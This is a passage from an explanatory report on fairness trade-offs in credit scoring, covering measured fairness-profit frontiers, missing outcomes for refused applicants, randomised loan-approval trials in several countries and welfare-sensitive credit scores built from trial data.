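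To compare sets of rules, they measure how much of the space between the worst and the best results a frontier covers. A value of 1 would mean that some rule gives the decision maker its best result and makes the groups equal at the same time. These are the values on the test sets when the aim is equal welfare:

| Dataset | One rule for all, plain threshold | One rule for all, lottery | Separate rules, plain thresholds | Separate rules, lottery |
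|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic hiring | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| German Credit | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Home Credit | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Sepsis patients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Separate rules for the two groups made a much bigger difference than lotteries did. When the aim was to help the worst-off group, lotteries changed the value by at most 0.02 on any dataset.

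Wilms and Heitz prove that plain thresholds are the best rules when groups are treated separately, provided that everyone in a group has the same payoffs, the chances of success are known, and thresholds can be maximums as well as minimums. In the German Credit experiment, the lender's payoff depends on the size and length of each loan, the scores are estimates, and all the plain thresholds are minimums. Any of these differences could explain why lotteries still produced the gains in the last column. The proof also doesn't cover institutions that have to use one rule for all groups, which is where lotteries helped most on the two synthetic datasets and Home Credit.

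Lotteries would probably be of little benefit to an ordinary bank. When Gupta and colleagues varied the lender's payoffs in the synthetic credit data, lotteries brought no improvement unless a repaid loan earned more than a default lost. In the earlier loan example, a repaid loan earns 100 and a default loses 400. Lotteries can also give two identical applicants different answers, which a lender would have to justify to the one it refused. In one of the German Credit solutions, the rule was almost a plain threshold for one sex and a gradual lottery for the other.

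### Fairness rules priced in profit

Studies of credit scoring usually leave out the borrower's payoffs and measure how a group fairness rule affects the lender's profit. Hardt and colleagues did this in an early study in 2016, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. Their lender broke even when 82% of borrowers avoided default, so a default cost it about 4.6 times what a repaid loan earned.

The most profitable policy set a separate threshold for each of four racial groups. A single threshold kept 99.3% of that profit, equal opportunity kept 92.8% and demographic parity kept 69.8%. Equalised odds, which requires equal acceptance rates across groups both among people who would repay and among those who would default, kept 80.2%. It is expensive because the lender has to judge every group as poorly as it judges the one for which the score works worst.

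The ranking of the rules is more reliable than the percentages, because "default" here meant falling 90 days behind on any account within 18 to 24 months. An 18% chance of that corresponds to only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader definition because it made the difference between equal opportunity and equalised odds easier to see.

More recent work on credit scores of Black and white Americans shows that a small drop in accuracy can come with a large loss for applicants. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) requires that accepted applicants repay at the same rate in both groups, and that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate in both groups if accepted. Without these requirements, 91% of accepted white applicants and 79% of accepted Black applicants repaid, while 20% of refused white applicants and 13%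 of refused Black applicants would have repaid. Under the best rule that met both requirements, 91% of accepted applicants in each group repaid, and 23% of refused applicants in each group would have. Accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8%.

A group's overall repayment rate is fixed, and it is the average of the rates among accepted and refused applicants, weighted by their numbers, so we can work out how many people the rule turned away. The acceptance rate must have fallen by 15 to 18 percentage points for Black applicants and by about 4 at most for white applicants. A regulator who looked only at accuracy would miss this, because the rule loses little accuracy.

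Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann made the broadest comparison of profits (*Fairness in Credit Scoring*, 2021). They used seven credit datasets of 1,000 to 307,511 loans, with default rates from 4% to 33%, and compared applicants under 25 with older ones. They assumed that a repaid loan earns 26.6% of the amount lent. They also assumed that after a default the lender recovers everything in 55% of cases, nothing in 10%, and a random share in the rest, so it loses 27.5% on average.

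They measured unfairness as the average of two gaps between the age groups, one in acceptance rates among people who would repay and one among people who would default. They then compared eight methods for reducing unfairness with an ordinary scoring model:

| Method | What it does | Change in profit | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Gives some past cases more weight in training | −23% | −61% |
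| Disparate impact remover | Alters features so that they no longer reveal the group | −11% | −5% |
| Prejudice remover | Adds a penalty for unfairness during training | −4% | −9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains the score against a second model that tries to guess the group | −14% | −3% |
| Meta fair algorithm | Limits unfairness during training | −7% | +21% |
| Reject option | Reverses uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group | −31% | −75% |
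| Equalised odds processor | Adjusts the finished decisions to equalise error rates | −60% | +11% |
| Platt scaling | Recalibrates the score separately for each group | −27% | +108% |

Three of the eight methods reduced profit and widened the gap. Those losses occurred because the methods worked poorly, so the average loss across all eight, 22%, overstates the cost of fairness.

The frontier in the same study gives a better estimate because it uses only the best result at each level of fairness. Bringing the gap below 0.2 cost 4.9% of profit on average, or less than one cent per euro lent, while closing it completely cost more than 35%. As the theory predicts, the first reductions in the gap cost much less than the last. But a gap of 0.2 is still large. A lender could accept 80% of the reliable older applicants and 60% of the reliable younger ones and stay within it, as long as the gap among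 defaulters was no bigger.

"Profit" in this study also differs from a lender's accounting profit because it subtracts the interest missed on every reliable applicant the lender refuses. This makes refusals look more expensive and lowers the threshold that maximises this measure from about 0.51 to 0.34.

The lender's assumed payoffs differ so much between these studies that their percentages can't be compared directly:

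| Study | Lender's loss on a default for every 1 gained on a repaid loan | Break-even repayment chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, German Credit, two years at 10% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Kozodoi and colleagues | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| Liu and colleagues, one of two versions | 4 | 0.80 |
| Hardt and colleagues | 4.6 | 0.82 |

### Is there a trade-off at all?

Some researchers think that the conflict between fairness and performance is mostly theoretical. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, looked at four programmes that can help only a fixed number of cases:

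- Johnson County in Kansas offers mental health support to 500 people at risk of being booked into jail.
- San Jose in California has too few inspectors to check all of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties for safety every year.
- El Salvador's education ministry wants to reach the 10,000 students most likely to drop out in one part of the country.
- A crowdfunding site for teachers might advise 1,000 projects that are unlikely to find funding. The researchers devised this programme themselves, using public data.

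In each case, they trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. They measured performance by precision, the share of selected cases that had the problem. They measured fairness by recall, the share of a group's cases with the problem that the programme reached, so equal recall is the same as equal opportunity. Without any fairness adjustment, recall was about 50% higher for white people than for others in the jail programme, and the disparity in the student programme was as large as 250%.

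The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group to equalise recall while keeping the total number selected the same. The disparities shrank greatly. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes, and these changes were statistically indistinguishable from zero, with p-values between 0.47 and 0.84. A more elaborate approach, which chose the best model for each group, did no better than adjusting the thresholds of a single model.

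The loss is small because, as with the first swaps in university admissions, the people exchanged have similar predictions. Even 50 exchanges of people whose predicted risks differ by 0.05 on average would reduce correct selections by only 2.5 out of 500, or half a percentage point.

However, a loss that is negligible to a public programme may matter to a lender. In the earlier loan example, a lender with a threshold of 0.80 makes 200 loans, of which 90% are repaid, and earns an average of 50 per loan. If the repayment rate fell to 89%, it would earn 45 per loan. A drop of one percentage point in precision would therefore cut its profit by 10%. The findings of Rodolfa and colleagues and of Kozodoi and colleagues can both be right, since the first study measures correct selections and the second measures profit.

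The programmes also differ from lending in what they are allowed to do. The public-policy study's only remedy is a separate threshold for each group. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) notes that US credit law is commonly read as forbidding separate models for different groups, and a lender that must apply one rule to everyone faces a harder trade-off. In the table of lotteries above, a single plain threshold covered between 0.01 and 0.29 of the space, while separate thresholds covered between 0.63 and 0.98.

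The public-policy study also doesn't measure welfare, because its models predict who will drop out of school or return to jail, not whom the programme would help. With equal recall, people who have a problem are equally likely to be selected whichever group they belong to, but the benefit could still be very uneven.

### How far to trust a measured frontier

A measured frontier also depends on how well the researchers searched for it. Wilms and Heitz compared two searches on census data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The first used a published algorithm that trains a model for accuracy and equal acceptance rates together, without access to a person's group. The second used an ordinary prediction model and tried 100 thresholds for each group, or 10,000 combinations. The second, simpler search found better compromises throughout.

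The method that used group membership also did better at the point of highest accuracy, where both groups should have the same threshold, so its use of group membership didn't fully explain its advantage. The algorithm it was compared with, which had no access to group membership, accepted some people just below the threshold and refused some just above it. When that algorithm had to reduce the gap in acceptance rates, it came close to setting different thresholds for the two groups. An experiment that used only this algorithm would have overstated the cost of fairness.

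Limited data causes another distortion. Fallah and colleagues study a planner who must use one linear model for two groups and chooses how much weight to give each group's prediction errors. She could reach any point on the frontier with unlimited data, but with a finite sample she gets a somewhat different model from the one she was aiming for, and its weighted error is always at least as high.

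A small overall increase can hide a large shift in error between the groups. If each group has a weight of one half, and one group's error rises by 3 while the other's falls by 2, the planner's weighted total rises by only 0.5. A bank could believe it had achieved the balance it intended while one group bore much more of the error.

A lender can get closer to the true frontier by choosing whose repayment records to collect. Fallah and colleagues find that if the lender already knows its applicants' characteristics, it should collect more records from the group that is given more weight, or whose characteristics or outcomes vary more. If it doesn't know them, and the predictors of default differ strongly between the groups, it should collect similar numbers from each. The distance between the measured frontier and the true one shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it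 takes about four times as many records.

German Credit is far too small by this standard. According to Kozodoi and colleagues, 19% of its 1,000 people are under 25. They used 40% of each dataset for testing, so the test set has about 76 people under 25. If 30% of those defaulted, as in the dataset as a whole, the error rate for young defaulters would be based on about 23 people, and changing one decision would move it by more than 4 percentage points.

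The neural network that Gupta and colleagues trained on the same dataset was right for 98% of the people in its training data and 72% of the others. Predicting that everybody would repay would be right about 70% of the time. The network had mostly memorised its training cases, so on this dataset the shape of the frontier depends more on the assumed payoffs than on any real ability to tell applicants apart. The gain from lotteries with separate rules also differed between training and test data. They raised the share of the space covered from 0.82 to 0.91 on the training data and from 0.63 to 0.96 on the test data.

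### The people missing from the records

Selective labels are the most serious problem for these experiments. A larger dataset does not solve it, because it still lacks outcomes for the people a more generous rule would accept.

Suppose 100 people on low incomes applied to a lender, whose staff interviewed them and approved the 30 who seemed most reliable. Twenty-four of them (80%) repaid. Only half of the 70 refused applicants would have repaid, but nobody knows this. The lender's records don't include the interviews, so a model trained on the 30 approved borrowers estimates that people on low incomes have a 0.8 probability of repaying, and it gives that score to every future applicant on a low income.

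With the payoffs from the loan example, a lender that relied on this score and stopped interviewing would expect to break even on these applicants and would expect each of them to gain 200. For people like the 70, it would actually lose 150 per loan and the borrower would gain 50. The lender could not detect this from the test set, because that also consists of approved borrowers, and 80% of them repaid, as the model predicted.

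The error can also go the other way. If the staff had refused people out of prejudice, the 70 might have repaid as often as the 30, and a lender wary of its own records would keep turning away good customers. The records are the same in both cases. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) lists training on previous lending data among the reasons credit models perform below their potential. Fallah and colleagues add that some groups have fewer recorded repayments than others, so lenders know less about them.

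The problem of unobserved outcomes varies between the datasets. Hardt and colleagues partly avoided it by counting a default on any account, since someone refused by one lender may have accounts elsewhere. As a result, their outcome differs from repayment of the loan in question. In the public-policy study, the county can see who returns to jail whether or not it offered them help, but San Jose's inspectors find violations only in the buildings they visit.

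Some statistical methods try to account for the missing outcomes. Fallah and colleagues mention a 2026 framework for drawing conclusions about the frontier when only some outcomes are observed. Such methods can estimate how uncertain the frontier is, but reducing that uncertainty requires assumptions about the refused applicants or new data on them.

A lender could collect the data by accepting some applicants below its threshold at random, recording how they repay, and comparing them with similar applicants it refused. Gupta and colleagues cite several studies that recommend random decisions because a lender that always applies the same threshold never finds out if it was wrong about the people below it.

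## Randomised loan approvals: what happened to borrowers and lenders at the margin

Lenders in South Africa, the Philippines, Bosnia, Nigeria and Kenya have collected data of this kind by approving some applicants at random. Such a trial measures both scores in the weighted rule. Repayments show what the extra loans earn or cost the lender. Because chance alone decides which applicants in the trial get a loan, those refused show how the borrowers would have fared without one. For example, the difference between the two groups' average incomes estimates the average treatment effect on income.

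Real trials are messier, because staff overrule the computer and applicants change their minds. Researchers therefore compare everybody the computer picked for approval with everybody it didn't pick, whether or not they got a loan. If they compared actual borrowers with everybody else, they would bring back the original problem, since staff lend to the people they trust most. To find the effect on the borrowers themselves, they calculate

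effect of a loan = (average outcome if picked − average outcome if not) / (share who borrowed if picked − share who borrowed if not).

If half of the picked applicants borrow and none of the others do, the effect on borrowers is twice the difference between the groups.

### South Africa: four-month loans at 200% a year

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports a trial with one of South Africa's largest lenders to the working poor. The lender's standard first loan ran for four months at an annual rate of about 200%, so someone who borrowed 1,000 rand paid back 1,470. The median loan was $127, or 40% of the median borrower's monthly income.

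In late 2004, loan officers at eight branches sorted about 2,900 new applicants. They approved 1,405 and rejected 705 as clearly unfit to borrow and another 787 as borderline. A computer then picked 325 of the 787 at random for the officers to approve. The trial took no loan away from anybody who would normally have got one. The officers had a financial reason to avoid risk, and only 53% of the picked applicants received a loan.

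Six to twelve months after the applications, when the first loans had fallen due, a survey firm interviewed 626 of the 787 households. The applicants picked at random were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than the other borderline applicants. Their households were also 5.8 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month; 14% of the whole sample had. Their income was higher by about 16% of the median, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. Everybody in the trial had a job when they applied, and transport was one of the most common uses of borrowed money, so Karlan and Zinman think the loans helped people get to work and keep their jobs.

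The direction of the job effect is more believable than its size, which is probably too large to take at face value. About half of the picked applicants got loans, so the effect implies a gain of about 22 percentage points for each borrower. At least 80% of the comparison group were working, so a gain that large would require practically every borrower to keep a job. When the surveyors asked about job history instead, picked applicants were only 2.8 percentage points less likely to have left a job since applying.

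The picked group scored 0.15 standard deviations worse on a combined measure of depression and stress, though this difference could just about be chance. Across all outcomes combined, the picked group did slightly better, by 0.07 standard deviations. Karlan and Zinman also checked credit records up to 27 months after the applications to see if the loans had led people into a debt trap. Picked applicants were more likely to have a credit score, and their scores were no lower than those of the others.

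The lender made 172 of these extra loans. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of them in full, compared with 76.4% of the regular first loans. The lender earned about $32 on each extra loan after an allowance for staff time, well below its profit on a regular loan. Karlan and Zinman warn that the $32 figure depends on debatable assumptions, but the lender's managers thought the profit was comfortably high enough.

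Borrowers and the lender both gained, which suggests that the lender's old threshold was stricter than its profit required, as its managers had suspected when they agreed to the trial. The $32 profit per loan comes only from applicants whom the officers accepted on a second look. The lender would probably have earned less per loan if it had approved all 325.

### Manila: smaller businesses and no rise in income

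*Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a trial with First Macro Bank, which lends to owners of corner shops, food stalls and other tiny businesses around Manila. The median loan was about $220, repaid weekly over 13 weeks at roughly 60% annual interest. Scoring software rated applicants from 0 to 100, refused those below 31 and approved those above 59. It decided the rest at random, with a 60% chance of approval for scores up to 45 and an 85% chance for higher scores.

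This middle band held 1,601 of the 2,158 applicants whom the bank scored, so "marginal" in Manila covered most applicants, a much broader group than the borderline refusals in South Africa.

*Microcredit in Theory and Practice* (Karlan and Zinman, 2011) reports results for 1,113 people in Manila, 11 to 22 months after they applied for microcredit, which is small loans to very small businesses. Households in the refused group had an average of 1.38 businesses and 0.88 paid employees. Those in the approved group had 0.10 fewer businesses and 0.27 fewer employees, although microcredit is meant to help businesses grow. Their subjective well-being was also slightly lower.

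Business profits may have risen, particularly among men, but men made up only 15% of the sample and the difference between the sexes could be due to chance. Karlan and Zinman found no change in household income or food quality. Approved applicants reported that they could get more help from friends and family in an emergency, and they held less insurance. The researchers suggest that some owners had kept unproductive workers on as a favour within the family or neighbourhood, and that access to credit made such favours less necessary.

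If that is right, part of the harm fell on the dismissed workers, who had not applied to the bank and were not in its survey. The weighted rule counts only the lender and its applicants, so it would leave these workers out.

### Bosnia: applicants whom loan officers thought too risky

*The Impacts of Microcredit* (Augsburg, De Haas and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial in which a Bosnian microcredit institution asked its loan officers to name applicants they would normally refuse but might accept if they took slightly more risk. Most lacked enough collateral, and about a third had a weak business plan. The officers told them about the study and offered them a 50% chance of a loan. The trial included 1,196 applicants, and nearly all who won a loan accepted it. The loans averaged about $1,000, ran for just over a year and had an annual interest rate of 22%.

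Fourteen months later, the borrowers were 6 percentage points more likely than the refused applicants to own a business, and their households were 8 points less likely to have income from wages. Total household income was no higher. Consumption per person was about 15% lower and savings were 36% lower. Augsburg and colleagues think the loans were often too small for what people wanted to buy, such as livestock or equipment, so borrowers added their own money. Less educated households, which had few savings, cut their spending on food.

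Teenagers aged 16 to 19 in borrowers' households worked more in the family business. Fewer of them seemed to attend school, but this result does not hold after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Several other results, including the falls in consumption and savings, also weaken when tested individually with that correction, although those two falls are clear when the researchers test them together. The survey reached 88% of the people who got loans but only 78% of those who didn't, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

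Lower spending doesn't necessarily mean the borrowers were worse off, because a family that buys a cow this year may eat better later. After 14 months, though, there was no sign of a benefit large enough to justify the lender's loss. The lender wrote off 26% of these loans, compared with 9% of its regular ones, and lost about $268 per borrower. If a dollar gained by the borrower counted as much as a dollar lost by the lender, each loan would have had to be worth at least $268 to the borrower to justify that loss.

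The trial took place during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, but the lender made both groups of loans over the same months, so the crisis does not explain why it earned a return of about 13% on its regular loans and −11% on the marginal ones. Differences in age, sex, marital status and economic status did not explain the marginal borrowers' extra defaults either. Within the marginal group, applicants whom officers had rated as trustworthy and competent were less likely to default. The officers evidently knew something that the ordinary application data left out, as did the interviewers in the earlier example of selective labels.

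### Why equal repayment rates gave opposite results

The marginal borrowers in South Africa and Bosnia repaid at almost the same rate, about 71%, yet one lender made money and the other lost it, mostly because they charged different interest rates. By the earlier break-even formula, a lender that loses the whole loan on a default needs a share 1/(1 + i) of its borrowers to repay, where i is the interest on a loan repaid on schedule.

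| Trial | Interest on a loan of 100 | Break-even share repaid | Share of marginal loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 47 | 68% | 71.5% |
| Manila | about 9 | 92% | 93% |
| Bosnia | about 13 | 88% | 71% |

The Manila figure counts every loan the bank did not write off, and a third of its loans were late at some point. The calculation leaves out staff costs and whatever defaulters paid before they stopped. It still reproduces the profit in South Africa and the loss in Bosnia, and it puts Manila close to break-even.

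Interest is a transfer from borrower to lender, so the rate that makes a marginal loan profitable also reduces the borrower's benefit. A South African borrower who repaid on time paid almost half the value of the loan in interest over four months. Karlan and Zinman measured the gains in jobs and food after borrowers had paid this interest. At the Bosnian interest rate, the same borrowers would have kept more money, but their lender would have had to refuse them or accept a loss.

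### Nigeria: approval and loan size at random

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* describes the Nigerian trial mentioned earlier, which varied both loan approval and loan limits. A phone app offered loans lasting about four weeks at 15% to 22% a month, and 46,937 new applicants entered the trial between August 2019 and February 2020. The lender approved half of them regardless of credit score, unless it suspected fraud, and applied its normal threshold to the other half. It also randomly set the limit on each approved applicant's first loan, from about $3 to $35.

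About three months later, the researchers had usable phone interviews with 1,618 of these people. Among applicants with scores below the threshold, automatic approval raised borrowing from the lender by about $30 and improved subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in answers to a standard questionnaire on symptoms of depression. Offering people a larger first loan made them borrow more but did not improve their well-being. Björkegren and colleagues can rule out large effects of either treatment, good or bad, on income and spending.

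The gain in well-being is surprisingly large. Cash transfer programmes give people far more money and don't ask for it back, yet they improve mental health by only about 0.1 standard deviations on average. Automatic approval raised the share of low-scoring applicants with any loan by only 37 percentage points, so if the whole gain went to these additional borrowers, each would have improved by about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is hard to believe. Some of the gain may come from knowing that a loan is available when needed, which would also explain why a larger loan added nothing.

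The survey results also call for caution. Applicants had to answer a text message to take part, so the analysis includes only about 3% of the people in the trial, and the researchers could only partly correct for this. Borrowers had also not yet repaid 46% of the money they had received, so many answered the survey after they had spent the loan but before they had borne its full cost.

In the sample, 7% of loans ended in default. A lender charging 15% a month breaks even, before running costs, when borrowers repay 87% of loans, so the business as a whole looks viable. But the 7% includes loans to customers who passed the normal threshold, and those who failed it may have defaulted more often.

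### Kenya: outcomes from people who came back

Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being*, report the largest gains. They used data from a Kenyan app lender, which the newspaper The Standard identifies as Tala in *Digital loans challenge credit norms, boost income*. From April 2018 the lender randomly approved some applications that its scoring model would have refused. Chen and colleagues found that these borrowers' monthly income rose by 20.8% relative to similar applicants whom the lender had refused, and that they became 23.5% more likely to have work. Phone records also showed more money per transaction and more travel between cities.

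The approvals were random, but the comparison is weaker than in a normal trial. The lender recorded income only when someone applied for a loan, so Chen and colleagues could measure changes in income only for people who applied again. They matched 5,023 borrowers with 4,352 refused applicants who had similar credit scores and had applied within 30 days of them, then compared each person's first and last applications.

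People who return to the lender can still differ after matching on their first application. A borrower who defaulted and gave up on the lender never enters the data, nor does a refused applicant who found a good job and no longer needed a loan. Both omissions would make the loans look better than they were. Applicants also have a reason to overstate their income to a lender.

Chen and colleagues checked their results using data that the app collected automatically, whether or not the person reapplied. The results for transactions and travel were similar, though people who deleted the app still dropped out of the data. The check did not cover income or employment, so the two most striking figures remain the least certain.

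### Does credit help or harm marginal borrowers?

*The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* (Robinson, Park and Blumenstock, 2022) is the source of the earlier finding that digital credit brings neither consistent benefits nor proven harm. It reviews eight studies, only three of which had solid results on welfare. One was the Nigerian trial. The other two compared people just above and just below a lender's cut-off. In Kenya, loans from the mobile-phone service M-Shwari helped households cope with unexpected losses of income, and in Malawi a similar product had small effects.

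One would expect small loans to have small effects. *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit*, a later summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that the average loan was under $3 in half of the studies on welfare. Loans that small cannot do much good, and studies of them are a weak test of whether larger loans would do harm.

The Malawian product also shows that a lender can profit from its customers' difficulties. About 15% of borrowers defaulted, yet the product made money because many others paid late and owed an extra 12.5% for each 15 days of delay, up to three times. Only a third of potential borrowers knew that late fees existed. In such a market, a marginal loan's profit is poor evidence that the borrower gained.

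The clearest evidence of harm is still Gathergood and colleagues' study of UK payday loans, in which approval led to more defaults and overdrawn accounts within months. The South African loans cost about 200% a year, so a high price alone can't explain why the results differ. They probably differ because of what borrowers would have done without the loan. The UK borrowers had bank accounts and other debts they could fall behind on. In much of the developing world, digital loans are the only formal credit available, and a refused applicant may have to turn to relatives or a moneylender.

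Borrowers' expectations may matter as well. *Instant Loans* cites a US study in which inexperienced payday borrowers underestimated how much they would borrow later. The Nigerian applicants overestimated their future borrowing. On average they put their chance of borrowing from the lender again within 30 days at 62%, but only 42% did so. People who don't foresee repeat borrowing are more likely to regret the first loan, and 94% of the Nigerian sample said they had no regrets.

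Loans to marginal applicants therefore seem most likely to help when they meet an urgent need, such as keeping a job, and the borrower has no cheaper source of credit. This explanation fits the results, but none of these trials tested it directly.

### Beyond the threshold and the first year

A lender can use trials like these to decide whether to lower its threshold a little, but not whether to lower it a lot, because the South African officers kept their 705 worst applicants out of the experiment. The results also don't show whether regular customers benefit from their loans, since no regular customers were refused loans in the South African and Bosnian trials.

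Most of the surveys took place between three months and two years after the application. A business that starts slowly could still become profitable after that, and a borrower who repays three loans could default on the tenth. In Bosnia, the lender kept lending to 24% of its marginal borrowers, a higher share than among its regular new borrowers, so it may have recovered part of its loss from those who proved reliable. The South African credit records cover the longest period, but they only measure repayment, not whether borrowers were better off.

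Each trial also changed only one lender's decisions. If every lender in a city lowered its approval threshold, one person could borrow from several of them, and these experiments did not test what would happen then. Another lender's customers may have different needs and borrowing options, as the contrast between South Africa and Bosnia suggests.

Results also differed between groups of borrowers. In South Africa the harm to mental health was statistically significant only among women, and in Nigeria the gain in well-being looked larger among the unemployed. Both differences could be due to chance, because the surveys covered only about 600 to 1,600 people and the subgroups were smaller still. In Manila the survey reached only 165 men. An algorithm that predicts which applicants will benefit has to learn from differences like these, which requires data on far more borrowers than measuring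 an average does.

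## Credit scores trained on randomised trials to predict both profit and borrower welfare

The weighted rule needs a welfare score for each applicant, but the average effect from a trial would give everyone the same score. A few research teams have therefore used trial data to train models that predict how much a loan will help a particular kind of borrower. By their estimates, a lender that also considers borrowers' welfare gives up between almost none and half of the extra profit that better predictions would bring.

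### Why repayment records cannot supply a welfare score

A model learns from examples of what it has to predict. A lender's records contain thousands of examples of repayment but none of a loan's treatment effect, because nobody both gets a loan and goes without it.

Surveying only borrowers doesn't show how much a loan helps them. Suppose borrowers with high credit scores rate their lives at 7 out of 10 and those with low scores rate theirs at 5. A model trained on these answers would pick the high scorers as the people who do best after a loan. If the lender also surveyed people it had refused at random, it might find that high scorers without a loan also answer 7, while low scorers without one answer 4. The loan would then have added nothing for high scorers and one point for low scorers.

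A lender cannot use ordinary rejected applicants for this comparison, because it did not reject them at random. Comparing applicants just above and below a cut-off, as Gathergood and colleagues did for payday loans, measures the effect only at the cut-off. To learn how the effect changes with the score, a lender needs applicants at many different scores who were approved or refused at random.

Some researchers work without a trial. CGAP, a partnership of development funders that studies financial services for poor people, has worked with five financial institutions across 19 countries. It applies machine learning to their existing records to find which borrowers and loan terms go with good or bad outcomes. This is much cheaper than a trial, but any such method must assume that the records include whatever influenced both the loan and the outcome. That would have been wrong in Bosnia, where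 loan officers knew things about their applicants that the application data left out.

Even a trial estimates effects much less precisely than repayment. Suppose researchers interview 1,600 people, half of them approved for a loan and half refused, and measure well-being on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is 0.025 for the average well-being of the whole sample and 0.05 for the effect of approval. If the researchers split the sample into quarters by credit score, the standard error is 0.1 for the effect in each quarter and 0.14 for the difference in effect between two quarters. The effects in two quarters would have to differ by about 0.28 before the researchers could rule out chance. That is as large as the average gain among low-scoring applicants in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*.

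### Nigeria: two forests and one rule

*Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023), an anonymous submission to a machine learning conference, applied the weighted rule from Rolf and colleagues to the 1,618 customers surveyed in the Nigerian trial. Profit was the amount a customer repaid minus the amount they borrowed. Welfare was the survey's index of subjective well-being, which combined the depression questionnaire with a question about life satisfaction.

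The researchers estimated both scores with random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. Each tree sorts people into groups using questions such as whether their credit score is above 0.4. For the profit score, the algorithm chooses questions that separate profitable customers from unprofitable ones. For the welfare score, it chooses questions that separate groups in which approval made a big difference to well-being from groups in which it made little. The trees were "honest", which means that the algorithm used one part of the data to choose the questions and another part to measure the effect in the resulting groups. Otherwise, it would select some groups that had done well by luck, and the estimates would count that luck as an effect.

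Each forest had 1,000 trees. The researchers predicted each customer's profit and welfare using only trees trained without that customer's data, then put the two predictions into the weighted rule with different values of α.

Predicted profit rose with the credit score, while predicted gains in well-being were clearest among people with the lowest scores, on whom the lender expected to lose money. Predicted profit and predicted gains in well-being therefore tended to move in opposite directions. In the model from Rolf and colleagues, this is the case where the best rule yields the least and errors do the most harm. The trial's organisers had hoped for the opposite. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Providing Digital Loans to Assess their Impact on the Welfare of Users* (2022) described a planned welfare score on which a high value would also mean that the person was more likely to repay.

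Under the rule with the highest predicted profit, the average predicted effect on customers' well-being was negative. The researchers took this to mean that a lender that only maximises profit does its customers no good on average. Small departures from that rule helped a lot:

- Giving up 0.1% of profit raised average predicted welfare by 11%.
- Giving up 1% of profit raised it by roughly 61%.
- With equal weights (α = 0.5), profit was 27% lower than with α = 0.1, and predicted welfare was almost 300% higher.

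With α = 0.1, the lender approves some people who would gain a lot but probably cost it money, and it still lends to profitable customers who gain nothing. With α = 0.5, it also refuses many of those profitable customers.

### Checking the Nigerian estimate

The percentages are hard to interpret because they are measured from a baseline close to zero. The paper's chart of the frontier shows average predicted welfare from −0.1 to 0.4, with the profit-maximising rule below zero. If that rule is at −0.05, say, and the percentages start from there, a gain of 11% is an improvement of about 0.006, and a gain of 61% still leaves the average customer slightly worse off for having borrowed. The value of α has no natural meaning either, because profit is money and welfare is an index, so "equal" weight depends on how the researchers scaled the two.

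A more serious problem is that the researchers used the model's predictions both to choose borrowers and to calculate the gains. Suppose a loan raises everybody's well-being by 0.1, but because of chance errors the model predicts 0.3 for half of the applicants and −0.1 for the other half. A rule that accepts the first half will seem to produce a gain of 0.3 per borrower, three times the true figure. It will also turn away the other half to protect them, although they would have gained just as much. Predicting each customer's gain from trees that never used that customer's data reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. The researchers trained the model on the whole sample, so they had no new customers on whom to check whether people with high predicted gains actually gained more.

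The trial also has a gap that affects the negative average. People above the lender's usual threshold could get loans in both halves, so there is no refused group to compare them with, and the paper does not discuss how the welfare forest deals with this. The profit-maximising rule probably lends mostly to these people, so the finding that ordinary lending leaves customers no better off rests on the data where the trial is least informative. The predicted gains at low scores are better supported, because the lender approved some of those applicants and refused others at random.

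The credit score was also the only fact about a customer that the forests used. Two people with the same score get the same predicted benefit, even if one has savings and the other is about to lose a job. The welfare-sensitive rule therefore only chooses ranges of the existing credit score, and a richer model might find policies that are better for both the lender and borrowers. The researchers acknowledge that their simple models make prediction errors and that their frontier may not be the best achievable. They had no data on the lender's fixed costs. If each loan costs something to process, a policy that makes many more small loans gives up more profit than the 0.1% or 1% they calculated.

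The three-month horizon is the limit that borrowers should probably worry about most, since many of those interviewed had not finished repaying.

Björkegren (2023), one of the trial's organisers, listed "Welfare Sensitive Credit Scoring" as research in progress in a CV from July 2023. No later version or test on new applicants seems to have been published.

Such a test need not be large. Suppose the ordinary rule refuses 10% of applicants whom the new rule would accept, and a loan raises their well-being by 0.3 standard deviations. If the lender applied each rule to a random half of all applicants, the average well-being of the two halves would differ by only 0.03 standard deviations, and a reliable test would take about 35,000 interviews. If it instead randomised only the applicants on whom the rules disagree, the difference would be 0.3 and about 350 interviews would be enough. The lender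 would have to score about 3,500 applicants to find them, which is easy for an app that had 46,937 applicants during the original trial.

### Using the same kind of data to raise profit

A lender can also use trial data only to find the most profitable applicants. Athey, Fava and colleagues (2026), in *Profits and Social Impacts*, asked what would happen if the lenders in the South African, Philippine and Bosnian trials did this. Random approval helps here too, because the lender can see how well people it would normally have refused repay their loans.

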